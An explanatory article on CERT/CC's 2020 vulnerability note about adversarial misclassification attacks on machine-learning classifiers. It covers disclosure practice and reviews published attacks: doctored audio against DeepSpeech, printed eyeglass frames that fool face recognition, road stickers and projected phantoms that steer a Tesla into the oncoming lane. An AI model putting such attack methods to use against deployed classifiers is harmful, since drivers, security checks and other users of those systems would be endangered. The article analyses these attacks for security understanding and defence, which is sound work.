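# CERT/CC's 2020 vulnerability note on misclassification attacks against machine-learning classifiers

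## What is CERT/CC, and what does a vulnerability note normally do?

CERT/CC vulnerability note VU#425163 is a public security advisory about machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University published it on 19 March 2020 and last updated it on 4 June 2020. The note focuses on classifiers trained by gradient descent, a very common method. An attacker who can influence the inputs to such a classifier can make it give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. Most security advisories describe a bug in a product and tell its users which patch to install. For this note, CERT/CC had no patch to offer, notified no vendors and listed none as affected.

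### CERT/CC and its role

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a Computer Emergency Response Team in December 1988, after a self-replicating program got into many defense and research computers. It put the team's coordination center, CERT/CC, at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon. In its press release, DARPA (1988) argued that computers and networks were too varied for any one organization to employ all the necessary experts, so the center would maintain contacts with experts and bring the right ones together. The center still does this. The US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now sponsors it, according to a credit at the foot of CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database*.

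In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. A finder discovers the vulnerability, and a reporter, usually the same person, tells the vendor, who makes or maintains the product. The vendor writes a fix, and the deployer, who runs the product, has to install it. If the public hears of the flaw first, attackers can use it while users have no defense. But finders feel they must publish on their own to make vendors act if vendors can delay indefinitely. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the people who can fix the flaw hear of it first and everybody else hears later, if possible on an agreed date.

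In many cases, the person reporting a flaw can deal directly with the vendor. A coordinator such as CERT/CC gets involved when the vendor does not answer, when the vendor and reporter disagree about whether the flaw is real or serious, or when many vendors ship the same faulty code and the reporter cannot identify them all.

### An ordinary case

In the ideal sequence that CERT/CC describes, the reporter writes to the vendor, who checks the report and quickly acknowledges it. The two then agree on a publication date and say nothing publicly until then. During this embargo, the vendor writes the patch, which the reporter may get to test, and they exchange drafts of their advisories. The patch and the advisories come out together on the agreed date.

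Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC forwards a report to the affected vendors as soon as is practical and discloses the vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch is available. It may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. It publishes a vulnerability note on its website that credits the reporter and includes any statements from vendors, even those that dispute CERT/CC's assessment.

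CERT/CC's *pppd vulnerable to buffer overflow due to a flaw in EAP packet* came out on 4 March 2020, about two weeks before the machine-learning note, and is typical of what the center publishes. The program pppd sets up internet links over modems, DSL lines and some private networks. Ilja Van Sprundel of the security firm IOActive found that it incorrectly checked the length of certain incoming data before copying them into a fixed-size space in memory. Without logging in, an attacker could send too much data, overwrite the neighboring memory and possibly run their own code. The program often runs with full control of the machine.

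According to CERT/CC, the flaw became public on 2 February, so no full embargo covered this case. By 7 February engineers at the Linux company Red Hat had logged it in their bug tracker, under *CVE-2020-8597 ppp* (2020), with a link to the patch that pppd's developers had written. That patch did not fix the products into which many other companies had built pppd, so CERT/CC still had to notify those companies. It notified a first project on 5 February, most makers of operating systems on 11 February, and many makers of routers and network equipment on 13 and 19 February. OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, had repaired packages by 20 February. CERT/CC published its note on 4 March, and IOActive's own advisory (2020), which opens with the same title, has the same date.

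The finished note explains the faulty check, names the affected versions (2.4.2 through 2.4.8), links to the patch and says that patching is the only remedy. It also lists 102 vendors. Nineteen were affected and 15 were not, some because they had never shipped pppd. CERT/CC had no answer for the rest.

The work has not changed much since. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026) is a note on programs that fail to recognize two spellings of one file name as the same file. The center notified Apple on 20 May 2026 and published the note on 16 November, far more than 45 days later. Apache Commons, one of the projects it contacted, rejected the report and blamed other people's code.

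### Fixes, identifiers and scores

The pppd case also shows the difference between a fix and a mitigation. A fix removes the flaw, by a patch or by retiring the system, while a mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. The patch was the fix. Red Hat had also provided a mitigation by compiling its copies of pppd with a protection that detects overwritten memory and stops the program, so an attack that might have taken over the machine would probably only crash pppd.

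CERT/CC gives each case a serial number called a VU number, such as VU#782301 for pppd and VU#425163 for the note on classifiers. A CVE-ID, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, identifies a single vulnerability worldwide; pppd's is CVE-2020-8597. The program began in 1999 under MITRE, a US research organization, which has handed the job of assigning CVE-IDs to other organizations, including CERT/CC. These are called CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs. There were about 120 in 2020, and the CVE Program counted more than 400 at its 25th anniversary. A case with a VU number may not have a CVE-ID, because CERT/CC sometimes writes about matters that fall outside the CVE program.

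*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) describes the practical consequences of a flaw having no CVE-ID. The US National Vulnerability Database includes only flaws that have a CVE-ID. In government rules about patching, "known" vulnerabilities usually means those in the database, so a federal civilian agency need not patch a flaw without a CVE-ID. Commercial scanning tools also rely on CVE-IDs, which they look up after identifying a product and its version.

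A weakness is a type of flaw that many separate vulnerabilities can share. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogs these types. The pppd flaw belongs to CWE-120, copying data into memory without checking its size, as do many bugs in unrelated programs.

The last label is a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10. The pppd vulnerability scored 9.3, based on six ratings. Three describe how an attacker can exploit it (over a network, with moderate difficulty and without logging in), and three describe the possible damage (complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability). The security company Sophos, in *Prioritizing patching*, describes patching the highest-scoring vulnerabilities first as common and in some industries mandatory.

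### Four levels at which a flaw can lie

Spring and three colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how abstract the faulty thing is. Three of the four had co-written the note some months earlier, so the scheme also serves to explain their own decision, but it is still sensible.

The lowest level is configuration. If a careless administrator lets every user of a Linux machine change the files in the directory that holds its basic programs, that machine is vulnerable even though nothing is wrong with Linux. The next level up is implementation, the code that a vendor ships. The pppd flaw is at this level, as are most vulnerabilities that people talk about. One can usually describe them by listing the affected version numbers.

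A protocol is an agreed way for devices to exchange information, and many vendors write their own software to follow it. In July 2024, CERT/CC published a note on forgery attacks against RADIUS, a protocol that many networks use to check logins. When a protocol is flawed, every program that follows it correctly has the same flaw, and the repair has to start with whoever maintains the protocol.

The top level is the algorithm, the mathematical procedure on which protocols are built. Until recently, flaws at this level meant flaws in cryptography. In the early 1990s, codebreakers exposed flaws in DES, an encryption algorithm then in wide use, and every protocol built on DES inherited them, as did every implementation of those protocols. Such cases have become rare. The last important one was probably the practical attacks in 2008 on MD5, a method for making digital fingerprints of files.

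Machine-learning software can have flaws at the lower levels, like any other software. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has had memory bugs like the one in pppd, and they received CVE-IDs in the normal way. CERT/CC's note differs because it places the flaw at the top level, in the training algorithm.

### Classifiers, training and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as an email or a photograph, and returns a label, such as "spam" or "stop sign". It computes the label using a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small spam filter may have one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. A neural network, the kind of classifier used for most image and speech recognition, can have many millions.

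Developers set these parameters by training the classifier on examples with known labels. They choose a loss function, which measures how wrong the classifier is on an example, and training automatically searches for parameters that make the average loss small. A common choice, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%.

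Gradient descent searches for parameter values that give a low loss. The training program calculates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Each round replaces θ with θ − η·∂L/∂θ, where θ stands for the parameters, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version for neural networks, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples in each round.

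An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately made or altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. Against a neural network, the attacker can use nearly the same calculation the developer used to train the network, adjusting the input instead of the parameters. The attacker works out which slight change to each pixel would most increase the loss for the true label, or most reduce it for the label they want, and changes the picture accordingly. Researchers usually cap the total change at a small amount, called the perturbation budget and written ε, so that a person would still see the original picture.

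That method requires full access, which lets the attacker inspect the model. An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. They can still train a substitute model on similar data, attack the substitute, and try the result on the real target, where it often works too.

### What researchers knew before March 2020

Spammers were evading classifiers by hand before anyone had a theory of it. Suppose a filter adds up a weight for each word in a message and blocks any message with a total above 1. "Winner" has a weight of 3, so a message containing it gets blocked. "Minutes", "agenda" and "invoice" appear mostly in legitimate mail and have a weight of −1 each. If a spammer adds those three words to the end of the message, the total drops to 0 and the filter lets it through with the sales pitch unchanged.

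*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the academic study of such tricks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to a message could defeat these simple additive filters while leaving it readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. Outside academia, spammers began in 2005 to put their text into pictures, which text filters could not read. When filters began extracting text from pictures, the spammers added visual noise.

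In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning was fit for use against an opponent, and distinguished attacks on a trained classifier (evasion) from attacks on its training data (poisoning). CERT/CC's note concerns evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes an early poisoning attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. After training on the attackers' messages, the filter treated every word in the attackers' dictionary as more suspicious, which put legitimate mail at risk of being marked as spam.

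Public attention came in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that neural networks for recognizing objects would mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to notice. The spam work came earlier, so Biggio and Roli are right that the many later papers dating the subject to 2014 repeat a misconception. But the field did become much larger after 2014. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in the two years before they wrote, and by the summer of 2020 Spring and colleagues could cite a tracker listing over 1,900 since 2014. Researchers had also shown that attacks could work outside the laboratory. In March 2019 security researchers used stickers on a closed road course to make a Tesla change lanes, one of the demonstrations that CERT/CC cites in the note.

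Researchers already knew about the flaw when CERT/CC wrote about it, but it was less well known among the people who buy and run software that contains a classifier. Spring and colleagues observed that machine-learning engineers rarely describe such problems in the terms of vulnerability management. They also saw no clear line of communication from the research community to the people who operate these systems.

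## What does the note say, and which attacks does it cite?

Allen Householder, Jonathan M. Spring, Nathan VanHoudnos and Oren Wright wrote the note, which is about a thousand words long. The text now online is revision 25. It has the usual parts of a CERT/CC vulnerability note, including an overview, a description, a solution, a vendor list and a severity score, but some of these suited the subject badly.

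The vendor list is empty because, as CERT/CC explains, the advisory is generic and describes no specific instance of the problem. The page shows a CVSS severity score of 0 only because all six ratings behind the score are blank. This is misleading, since a 0 on that scale means no severity.

CERT/CC makes a very broad claim in the overview, that an attacker can force "arbitrary misclassifications" on any machine-learning model trained by gradient descent. The damage depends on what the model is for and what system it belongs to. In the description, CERT/CC adds that an adversary who can interact with a model of this type can always fool it, though how much interaction they need is not always clear. An attacker with more access has less work to do. One who knows something about the training data, the model or the data it operates on can, with enough effort, craft an input that produces the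 result they want. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, that effort ranged from seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary hardware.

The note covers only two categories of attack, both taken from a taxonomy by Kumar and colleagues: perturbation attacks, in which the attacker slightly alters the data going into the model, and adversarial examples in the physical domain, in which the attacker alters something that a camera or microphone will pick up. It excludes other attacks on machine learning, and models trained by other methods. The note also warns that outsiders cannot easily tell which products have the flaw, because vendors seldom disclose what algorithms they use. It says CERT/CC knows of no specific practical solution, and recommends adversarial training, testing against known attacks and layered protection around the model.

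### The formal definition

In the middle of the description is a short piece of mathematics that is meant to pin the flaw down. It uses these symbols:

- x is the input, written as a list of numbers called a feature vector. For a picture, each number could be the brightness of one pixel.
- y is the label.
- f(θ, x) is the classifier with parameters θ, applied to x.
- L is the loss function.

The aim of training, in these symbols, is:

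θ⋆ = min_θ E_{x,y} L(f(θ, x), y)

E_{x,y} is the expected value, here the average loss over all possible pairs of input and label, weighted by how likely each pair is. θ⋆ is the best possible set of parameters. (Strictly, the formula needs "arg min" instead of "min", because "min" gives the lowest loss, not the parameters that achieve it.) For a neural network, finding θ⋆ often takes too much computation, so developers settle for parameters that are good enough. CERT/CC writes these as θ̂ and the finished network as f(θ̂, ·), where the dot stands for the input.

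The note then claims that if a developer has used stochastic gradient descent to find θ̂ for a neural network, it is possible to take an input x that the network labels y and find an altered input x′ that differs from x by less than "some arbitrary ε" but gets an arbitrarily different label y′.

The formal definition covers less than the overview does. Developers also use gradient descent to train much simpler models, such as additive spam filters. According to the overview, these are vulnerable too, but the formal definition excludes them unless such a filter counts as a single-layer neural network. The definition also doesn't mention access or effort, though the surrounding text relies heavily on both. It doesn't specify which inputs x it applies to, how to measure the difference between x and x′, or how small ε may be.

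### A worked example

We can check the claim by hand on a linear classifier with 1,000 input values, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05. The classifier multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results and a constant to get a score. It labels the input "safe" if the score is above 0 and "dangerous" if it is below. An input x has a score of +2, so its label is "safe".

To change the label, an attacker moves each input by 0.05, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, but 1,000 of them lower it by 2.5. The score drops from 2 to −0.5, which flips the label.

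If the classifier had 10 inputs, with weights of the same size and the same starting score, the same attack would lower the score by only 0.025, to 1.975. To succeed, the attacker would have to move each input by more than 4, which is impossible if inputs can only run from 0 to 1. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on the number of inputs, and pictures and sound have very many. A color picture 224 pixels on a side has about 150,000, and a second of speech recorded at 16 kHz has 16,000.

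The same arithmetic also gives a lower limit on ε. If no input may move by more than ε, the score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 50ε here. Canceling a score of 2 therefore takes an ε of at least 2/50 = 0.04, and no x′ within a smaller ε changes the label of this input.

So "arbitrary ε" cannot mean "every ε, however small". This is true of ordinary neural networks as well as linear classifiers. A network's scores change continuously with the input, so unless two labels are exactly tied for the highest score at x, the label stays the same in some region around x. The point is even clearer with digital data. A color value in an ordinary picture file has 256 possible levels, and if ε is smaller than the step between levels, the only picture within ε of x is x itself.

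Perhaps "arbitrary" means that some value of ε will do. The claim is then true but trivial, because a large enough ε lets the attacker replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a dog, and the network is right to change its answer. Or perhaps the attacker may choose x as well as x′. Then for any ε there are two nearly identical inputs with different labels, one on each side of a decision boundary. But every classifier that sorts continuous data into more than one class has such boundaries, even a perfect one, so the existence of these pairs doesn't show a vulnerability.

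Researchers had found something more specific. They choose a way to measure the change from x to x′ and a limit small enough that a person would give both the same label. For most inputs that an ordinarily trained network classifies correctly, they can then find an x′ within the limit that it misclassifies. The smallest limit that works varies by network and input, and one has to run the attack to find it. This is presumably what the four authors had in mind, and it is a serious flaw. But they stated it like a theorem, when it is an experimental finding about the networks and limits that people have tested.

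The size of an attack also depends on how it is measured. If an attacker on the 1,000-input classifier can change only 65 of the inputs, but by any amount, each must change by about 0.62 to cancel the score of 2. This attack is about 15 times as large as one spread over every input when measured by the largest change to any one input, but much smaller when measured by the number of inputs changed. Real attackers often face this restriction, because they can put a sticker on an object but cannot adjust every pixel in somebody else's camera.

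### Speech recognition

Four of the note's 11 references demonstrate attacks, which CERT/CC uses to illustrate the possible impact. The first example is automatic speech recognition. According to the note, an attacker who can choose the audio clip can freely choose the transcription.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, had shown this on Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech. They had full access to the network and its parameters. For each of the first 100 test clips in Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech, they chose 10 wrong transcriptions at random as targets. DeepSpeech produced the target phrase exactly in all 1,000 attempts.

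Carlini and Wagner compared the peak of the added noise with the peak of the clip, so their ε limits the largest change to any one sample, as in the worked example. The noise averaged 31 decibels below the clip, which makes its peak about 3% of the clip's. For most clips, this percentage was between 0.6% and 18%. They compare 31 decibels to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

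Their program looks for a change δ that keeps both the overall size of δ and the network's loss for the target phrase small. Each time it finds a δ that works, it lowers the limit on how loud the noise may be and continues from there, until it can find no further solution. If every ε were enough, however small, the search would never have a reason to stop.

The attack needed about 0.1 decibels more noise for each extra character in the target phrase. Making DeepSpeech transcribe words from classical music took more computation, and noise with a peak about 10% of the music's. Making it transcribe nothing from a clip of speech was easier, and the noise peaked at less than 0.6% of the speech's peak. Generating one adversarial clip took about an hour on a single graphics card of the time, or a few minutes per clip if the card worked on ten at once.

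The shortcut from the linear example, the fast gradient sign method, mostly failed here. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014. It calculates which direction of change in each input number would help the attacker, then moves every number one step in that direction. This often works on pictures, but on speech Carlini and Wagner could use it only to make a transcription wrong, not to produce a phrase they had chosen. The loss fell at first, then stopped falling, because DeepSpeech's processing of sound is far from linear.

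This demonstration matches the formal definition most closely of the four in the note. The change is small by a stated measure, the target is arbitrary, and the system is a neural network trained by gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner fed the files straight into the network, and the attack failed when they played the clips through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them. A little random noise also defeated the basic version. They could make clips that survived such noise, or conversion to MP3, by making the added sound about 10 or 15 decibels louder. CERT/CC's sentence is accurate for someone who uploads a file to a system they can inspect, but this experiment did not show that playing a doctored song near a voice assistant would work.

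DeepSpeech is long out of date, but other transcription systems had the same problem. A later paper with the same main title, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), tested a masking sound on five systems. At the quietest setting, human listeners got 10% of the words wrong, up from 7% for the clean recordings. DeepSpeech's error rate rose from 13% to 35%, and CMUSphinx's rose from 35% to 68%. Julius's error rate barely changed, but it was already 76% on the clean recordings. The masking sound only garbles the transcription, so it is a weaker attack than one that makes the system output words the attacker chose.

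### Eyeglass frames

The second example is face recognition. According to the note, an attacker wearing specially made eyeglass frames can make a system mistake them for anyone they choose, across many photographs and in different lighting.

The source for this is *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, which is CERT/CC's own university, and the University of North Carolina. They trained a neural network to draw patterns for eyeglass frames that would look like real frames and make a face-recognition network misidentify the wearer. It learned what real frames look like from thousands of pictures of glasses. The researchers had full access to the four face-recognition networks they attacked, two of which could recognize 10 people and two 143.

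For the physical tests, the researchers printed the patterns on glossy paper with an ordinary printer and stuck them to 3D-printed eyeglass frames. Three of the researchers wore the glasses and moved their heads in front of a camera, and the networks classified about 75 video frames from each recording. In the dodging tests, where the wearer only wanted to avoid recognition, the attack worked in at least 81% of the video frames in every test and in 97% on average.

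Impersonating a particular person was harder. Sharif and colleagues picked a target at random, and if the attack failed they picked another. They needed more than one try in 8 of the 12 combinations of wearer and network, and four tries in one case. For the final targets, the network identified the wearer as the target in 68% of video frames on average, with individual results ranging from 3% to 100%. CERT/CC's statement that the attacker can choose an arbitrary identity is therefore too strong for the physical glasses. It is more accurate for edited photographs, where impersonating random targets succeeded at least 88% of the time. The results do support the note's statement about lighting. When a lamp varied the room's brightness from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop, dodging worked in 96% of video frames and impersonation in 61%.

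The frames are a bad match for a small ε. In a 2016 version of the attack by the same group, they took up about 6.5% of the pixels in the face image, according to a survey, *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). That is the situation of the attacker who can touch 65 inputs out of 1,000 and has to change each of them a lot. Sharif and colleagues also tested what happens if the changes have to be small. On edited photographs, they started from glasses of one plain color and limited how far any color value could move, on a scale from 0 to 1:

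| Largest change allowed | Dodging succeeded | Impersonation succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 37–85% | 3–13% |
| 0.47 | 100% | 78–100% |
| No limit | 100% | 88–100% |

The ranges cover the four networks. The attack with the tightest limit also ran for fewer rounds (100 instead of 300), so the limit may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the results are relevant to both uses of "arbitrary" in the formal definition. A smaller ε made the attack fail more often, and forcing a label of the attacker's choosing took a larger ε than causing any wrong label. The comparison also favors the attacker, because it counts only the change to the glasses and not the glasses themselves, which were not in the original photograph.

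People could also sometimes tell that the frames were not real designs. In a survey of 301 people, participants judged real designs to be real 61% of the time, compared with 45% for the designs used in the physical attacks. That may well be good enough in an airport, where nobody expects a stranger's glasses to be a known brand. But the attack relies on people seeing the frames and thinking nothing of them, whereas ε is supposed to be a change that people overlook.

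Later work suggests that glasses remained a weak point. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) used an image generator to edit faces in ways meant to leave the person recognizable. Changing the eyeglasses was highly effective even against ArcFace, the most robust system it covers. Another paper, *Ghost Attack* (2026), describes a way to fool face recognition with an optical illusion in open space, without access to the model or a pattern computed for a particular target.

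### Stickers on the road

The third example is the sticker attack on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. CERT/CC writes that the stickers could force the car to change lanes "arbitrarily".

This comes from *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), a study of a Model S by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent. The researchers had broken into the car's Autopilot computer through a separate software flaw, which Tesla later fixed. This gave them query access to the neural networks, meaning they could feed in pictures and read the outputs. They could not usefully inspect the networks because Tesla had compiled parts of them into a form they could not take apart. The attacks they developed this way do not themselves require breaking into the car.

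Three of Tencent Keen Security Lab's experiments are relevant, and the note omits the one that best matches CERT/CC's definition. Tesla's automatic wipers rely on a network that uses camera images to score, from 0 to 1, how likely the windshield is to be wet. The lab started with 50 patterns of random noise, added each to a picture of a dry windshield and checked the scores. It then moved each pattern toward a mixture of that pattern's best version so far and the best version found among all 50. Each trial took at least a second, which ruled out most known query-access attacks. The score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204 and the wipers started running fast, though the original and altered pictures looked almost the same to a person.

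They couldn't reproduce that noise outside the computer, so they showed a computer-generated texture on a television within view of the camera, which also started the wipers. Tesla replied, in a statement that Electrek printed, that drivers would not face a television directly in front of the windshield and that this was not a safety or security issue.

In the second experiment, Tencent Keen Security Lab tried to make Autopilot fail to detect a lane line, and mostly failed. Adding noise to the picture worked only when the noise was strong. On a real road, the researchers succeeded only with patches around the line that they thought any driver would notice. They concluded that the lane recognition was robust, and guessed that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines.

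So they tried the reverse and looked for marks that the car would mistake for a line. In a camera picture, three tiny painted squares were enough. They then put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. With Autopilot steering, the car took the stickers for a continuation of the line on its right and followed them across the intersection into the oncoming lane. This is the experiment CERT/CC cites. The result was alarming, but it came from one maneuver at one intersection, with no reported success rate, so it doesn't support the word "arbitrarily".

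Whether the attack fits the definition depends on how the change is measured, since the stickers alter very few pixels but alter those completely. It is also debatable how wrong the network was, because it had to recognize worn or interrupted lines, and a row of marks on the road can look like one. Tencent Keen Security Lab put much of the blame on the rest of the system, which steered by the camera's lane lines alone and did not take into account that the line led into oncoming traffic. Tesla could correct that without changing the training algorithm. MIT Technology Review reported that Tesla called the attack unrealistic because a driver can override Autopilot at any time.

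### Projected images

CERT/CC adds that in January 2020 researchers demonstrated similar attacks using projections instead of stickers, for instance from drones. The car behaved similarly, but the projection attacks worked quite differently and do not fit the formal definition.

Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera unit that warns drivers of hazards and reads road signs. They used a projector or a screen to show the cameras "phantoms", flat images of people, cars, road signs or lane lines, and both systems treated the images as real. According to the team's own summary of *Phantom of the ADAS*, reprinted by Paganini (2020), the Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour for a projected person and followed projected lane lines across the yellow line into the oncoming lane. The Mobileye unit reported road signs that did not exist. The team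 did not have access to the models or need to compute anything, and the equipment cost a few hundred dollars.

An adversarial example x′ looks the same as x to a person, but the network classifies it differently. With a phantom, the person and the network agree on what the image shows. The projected figure is a picture of a human being, so "person" is a reasonable label for it. The change is also not limited to a small ε, since the road with the figure on it looks plainly different from the empty road. The car's mistake is to treat the figure as solid. The researchers stress that phantoms are not bugs. They blame the lack of training to tell real objects from fake ones, and when they trained a model to check an object's context, surface and reflected light, it separated phantoms from real objects almost perfectly. The more recent *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving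 Car Platforms* (2026) also distinguishes phantoms, which exploit what the model is supposed to do, from small-perturbation attacks, which exploit its vulnerabilities.

A car's camera system can make such mistakes without an attacker. *EyeDAS* (2022) mentions a Tesla that kept braking because of a bus advertisement with a picture of a person, and another that stopped for a billboard showing a stop sign. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light. A camera system trained by a method other than gradient descent could make the same mistakes. The phantoms fit the note's looser category of adversarial examples in the physical domain, which is probably why CERT/CC included them. They are good evidence that an attacker can manipulate a car through its camera, but hardly any evidence for the flaw that CERT/CC defined.

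Later in 2020, *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) reported that images shown for only a fraction of a second also fooled Tesla's next generation of hardware. In a follow-up, *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) hid a stop sign in a McDonald's commercial for half a second and played it on a television by a campus road. The car stopped in the middle of the road, relying on its camera even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a solid object where the sign appeared to be. *PHANTOM* (2025) tested more elaborate illusions in simulation, using drawings that look three-dimensional from the approaching car's position, again without access to the models. In sunny and cloudy conditions, the drawings worked every time at a distance of 7 to 8 meters, when it was too late for the car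 to react safely.

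## Why publish an advisory when no vendor can fix the flaw?

CERT/CC gives no reason in the note for publishing it. The best evidence is in its authors' other work: comments on a draft government taxonomy two months before the note, the workshop paper by Spring and colleagues seven months after it, and a 2014 talk by Householder. These suggest but don't establish that the authors wanted to get a well-known research result to the people who run the affected systems. The workshop paper is mostly about what would happen if such flaws got CVE-IDs, and it appeared after the decision to publish.

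### The usual steps

Coordinated disclosure starts with a finder, but this note has none. CERT/CC refers readers to two surveys for a brief history of the research in the place where it would normally thank the finder.

The next step is to tell the vendor, but Spring and colleagues found no good candidate for the vendor of gradient descent. A standards body that maintains an algorithm's specification can be an owner of sorts, and gradient descent has no such body. The researchers who published the basic stochastic version for training neural networks in the late 1980s come closest to being its vendor, but nobody expects them to maintain it.

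CERT/CC could still have notified the companies whose products use gradient descent if it had known which ones they were, but no list shows which products use which algorithms. Spring and colleagues expect some vendors to resist any attempt to create one, arguing that their choice of algorithm is intellectual property.

An embargo would have protected no one, because there was no patch to wait for and attackers could already read the papers and download working code. In the note, CERT/CC recommends three free software libraries that contain well-known attacks, so that developers can test their own models.

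### Embargoes and academic publication

CERT/CC avoided a conflict over disclosure by writing about an old finding. According to Spring and colleagues, researchers who study attacks on machine learning work under a "zero notification paradigm", publishing their results without first warning the people who develop or use the algorithm. Some security researchers do the same with ordinary software, but most of their colleagues disapprove.

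The two customs would conflict if someone discovered a new flaw in a widely used model, immediately posted a paper about it and got a CVE-ID for it. Every company running the model would then have a known vulnerability, with no patch and no advance warning. Spring and colleagues are almost certain that such conflicts will come, but do not predict which side will yield. They doubt that academics, who are under heavy pressure to publish quickly, would agree to wait.

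They do see one encouraging precedent in OpenAI's decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages over six months. The comparison is loose, though, because OpenAI was holding back its own product, which is easier than persuading a researcher to hold back a paper about someone else's product.

### The comments to NIST

In October 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on its draft *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. April Galyardt, Spring and VanHoudnos, the last two of whom later co-wrote the note, replied in January 2020 with the Software Engineering Institute's *Comments on NIST IR 8269*. They mainly objected that the draft followed the academic literature too closely. They wrote that this literature describes how algorithms behave but contains little about what an attacker might want from a real system.

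They argued that a system can be secure only relative to a policy that says what needs protecting. Their example is a program that counts the people in a video frame and can save a small picture each time it counts someone. One organization uses it at a door that requires a badge and a PIN, to catch anyone who slips in behind an employee. A pharmacy chain uses it to count customers waiting in line.

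Suppose the program overlooks people in winter hats. At the door this is a security problem, because an intruder can wear a hat. At the pharmacy it only makes the count less accurate, even if somebody has designed a hat to fool the program. The saved pictures help the first organization audit its door, but at the pharmacy they would violate a policy of protecting customers' identities.

The three also listed terms that researchers and security staff use differently. The draft uses "attack" to mean a method, but security staff also use it for an assault on a particular system. They already use "poisoning" for certain network attacks. The commenters asked NIST to map the researchers' terms to the definitions in its own security glossary. NIST has since replaced the draft with a taxonomy by Oprea and Vassilev (2023) and published another edition in March 2025.

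These comments fit the note's purpose better than its content. The commenters had told NIST that the literature concentrated too much on misclassification, and that an error is a security violation only under some policies. Two months later, two of them helped write an advisory about misclassification alone, which names no policy and calls every classifier trained by gradient descent vulnerable. By the reasoning in their comments, the pharmacy's people counter would not have a vulnerability. Perhaps they chose misclassification because the evidence was best there. They had also told NIST that research on attacks against classifiers was more mature than the rest and used more precise terms.

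### A trading zone

Spring and colleagues say their paper is meant to help create a "trading zone" between machine-learning engineers, software architects and security practitioners. They take the term from Peter Galison, a historian of science. Groups with different languages and customs can still trade if each wants something the other has and they share enough words to make the exchange. "Boundary objects", things that both sides recognize and can use for their own purposes, make this easier.

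A researcher could cite a flaw's identifier in a paper, and a security team could use the same identifier to track which of its systems have the flaw and what it has done about them.

Machine-learning researchers and security teams might need help understanding each other, partly because they mean different things by "threat model". In a machine-learning paper, it is an assumption the researcher states, often mathematically, such as that the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. In a security team, it is the result of investigating what real attackers can do or have done. Someone with permission to write to a file can usually change all of it, so a security analyst may see no reason why an attacker would stop at ε. The researcher uses the limit because it makes the problem tractable and reveals something about the model. Both are reasonable, but they could read the same experiment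 and disagree about whether it matters.

Spring and colleagues thought most efforts so far had tried to teach system owners the researchers' language, and that assigning identifiers would start to teach researchers the language of operational security. This is a sensible reason to publish a research finding as a vulnerability note.

But the paper expects only a modest benefit. An identifier "might start some conversations", and the researchers who found the flaw would probably be confused at first about why it needed one after so many years. The note was also poorly suited to starting those conversations, because it has no CVE-ID.

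### Buildings and aircraft

*Systemic Vulnerabilities* (Householder, 2014) helps explain how an old, unchanged algorithm can acquire a vulnerability. It presents a mock advisory for the Flatiron Building in New York, dated 1902, a year before the first airplane flight. The advisory warns of "inadequate defenses" against 315,000 pounds of aluminum, carrying 16,000 gallons of kerosene, hitting the building at 500 miles per hour.

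Householder uses CVSS to score the danger at several dates. The base score is 6.5 each time, because the building has not changed. The overall score also reflects whether anyone has shown that the attack works and whether there is a remedy. It rises from 7.6 in 1902 to 7.8 in 1946, the year after a bomber hit the Empire State Building, and to 7.9 in 2001.

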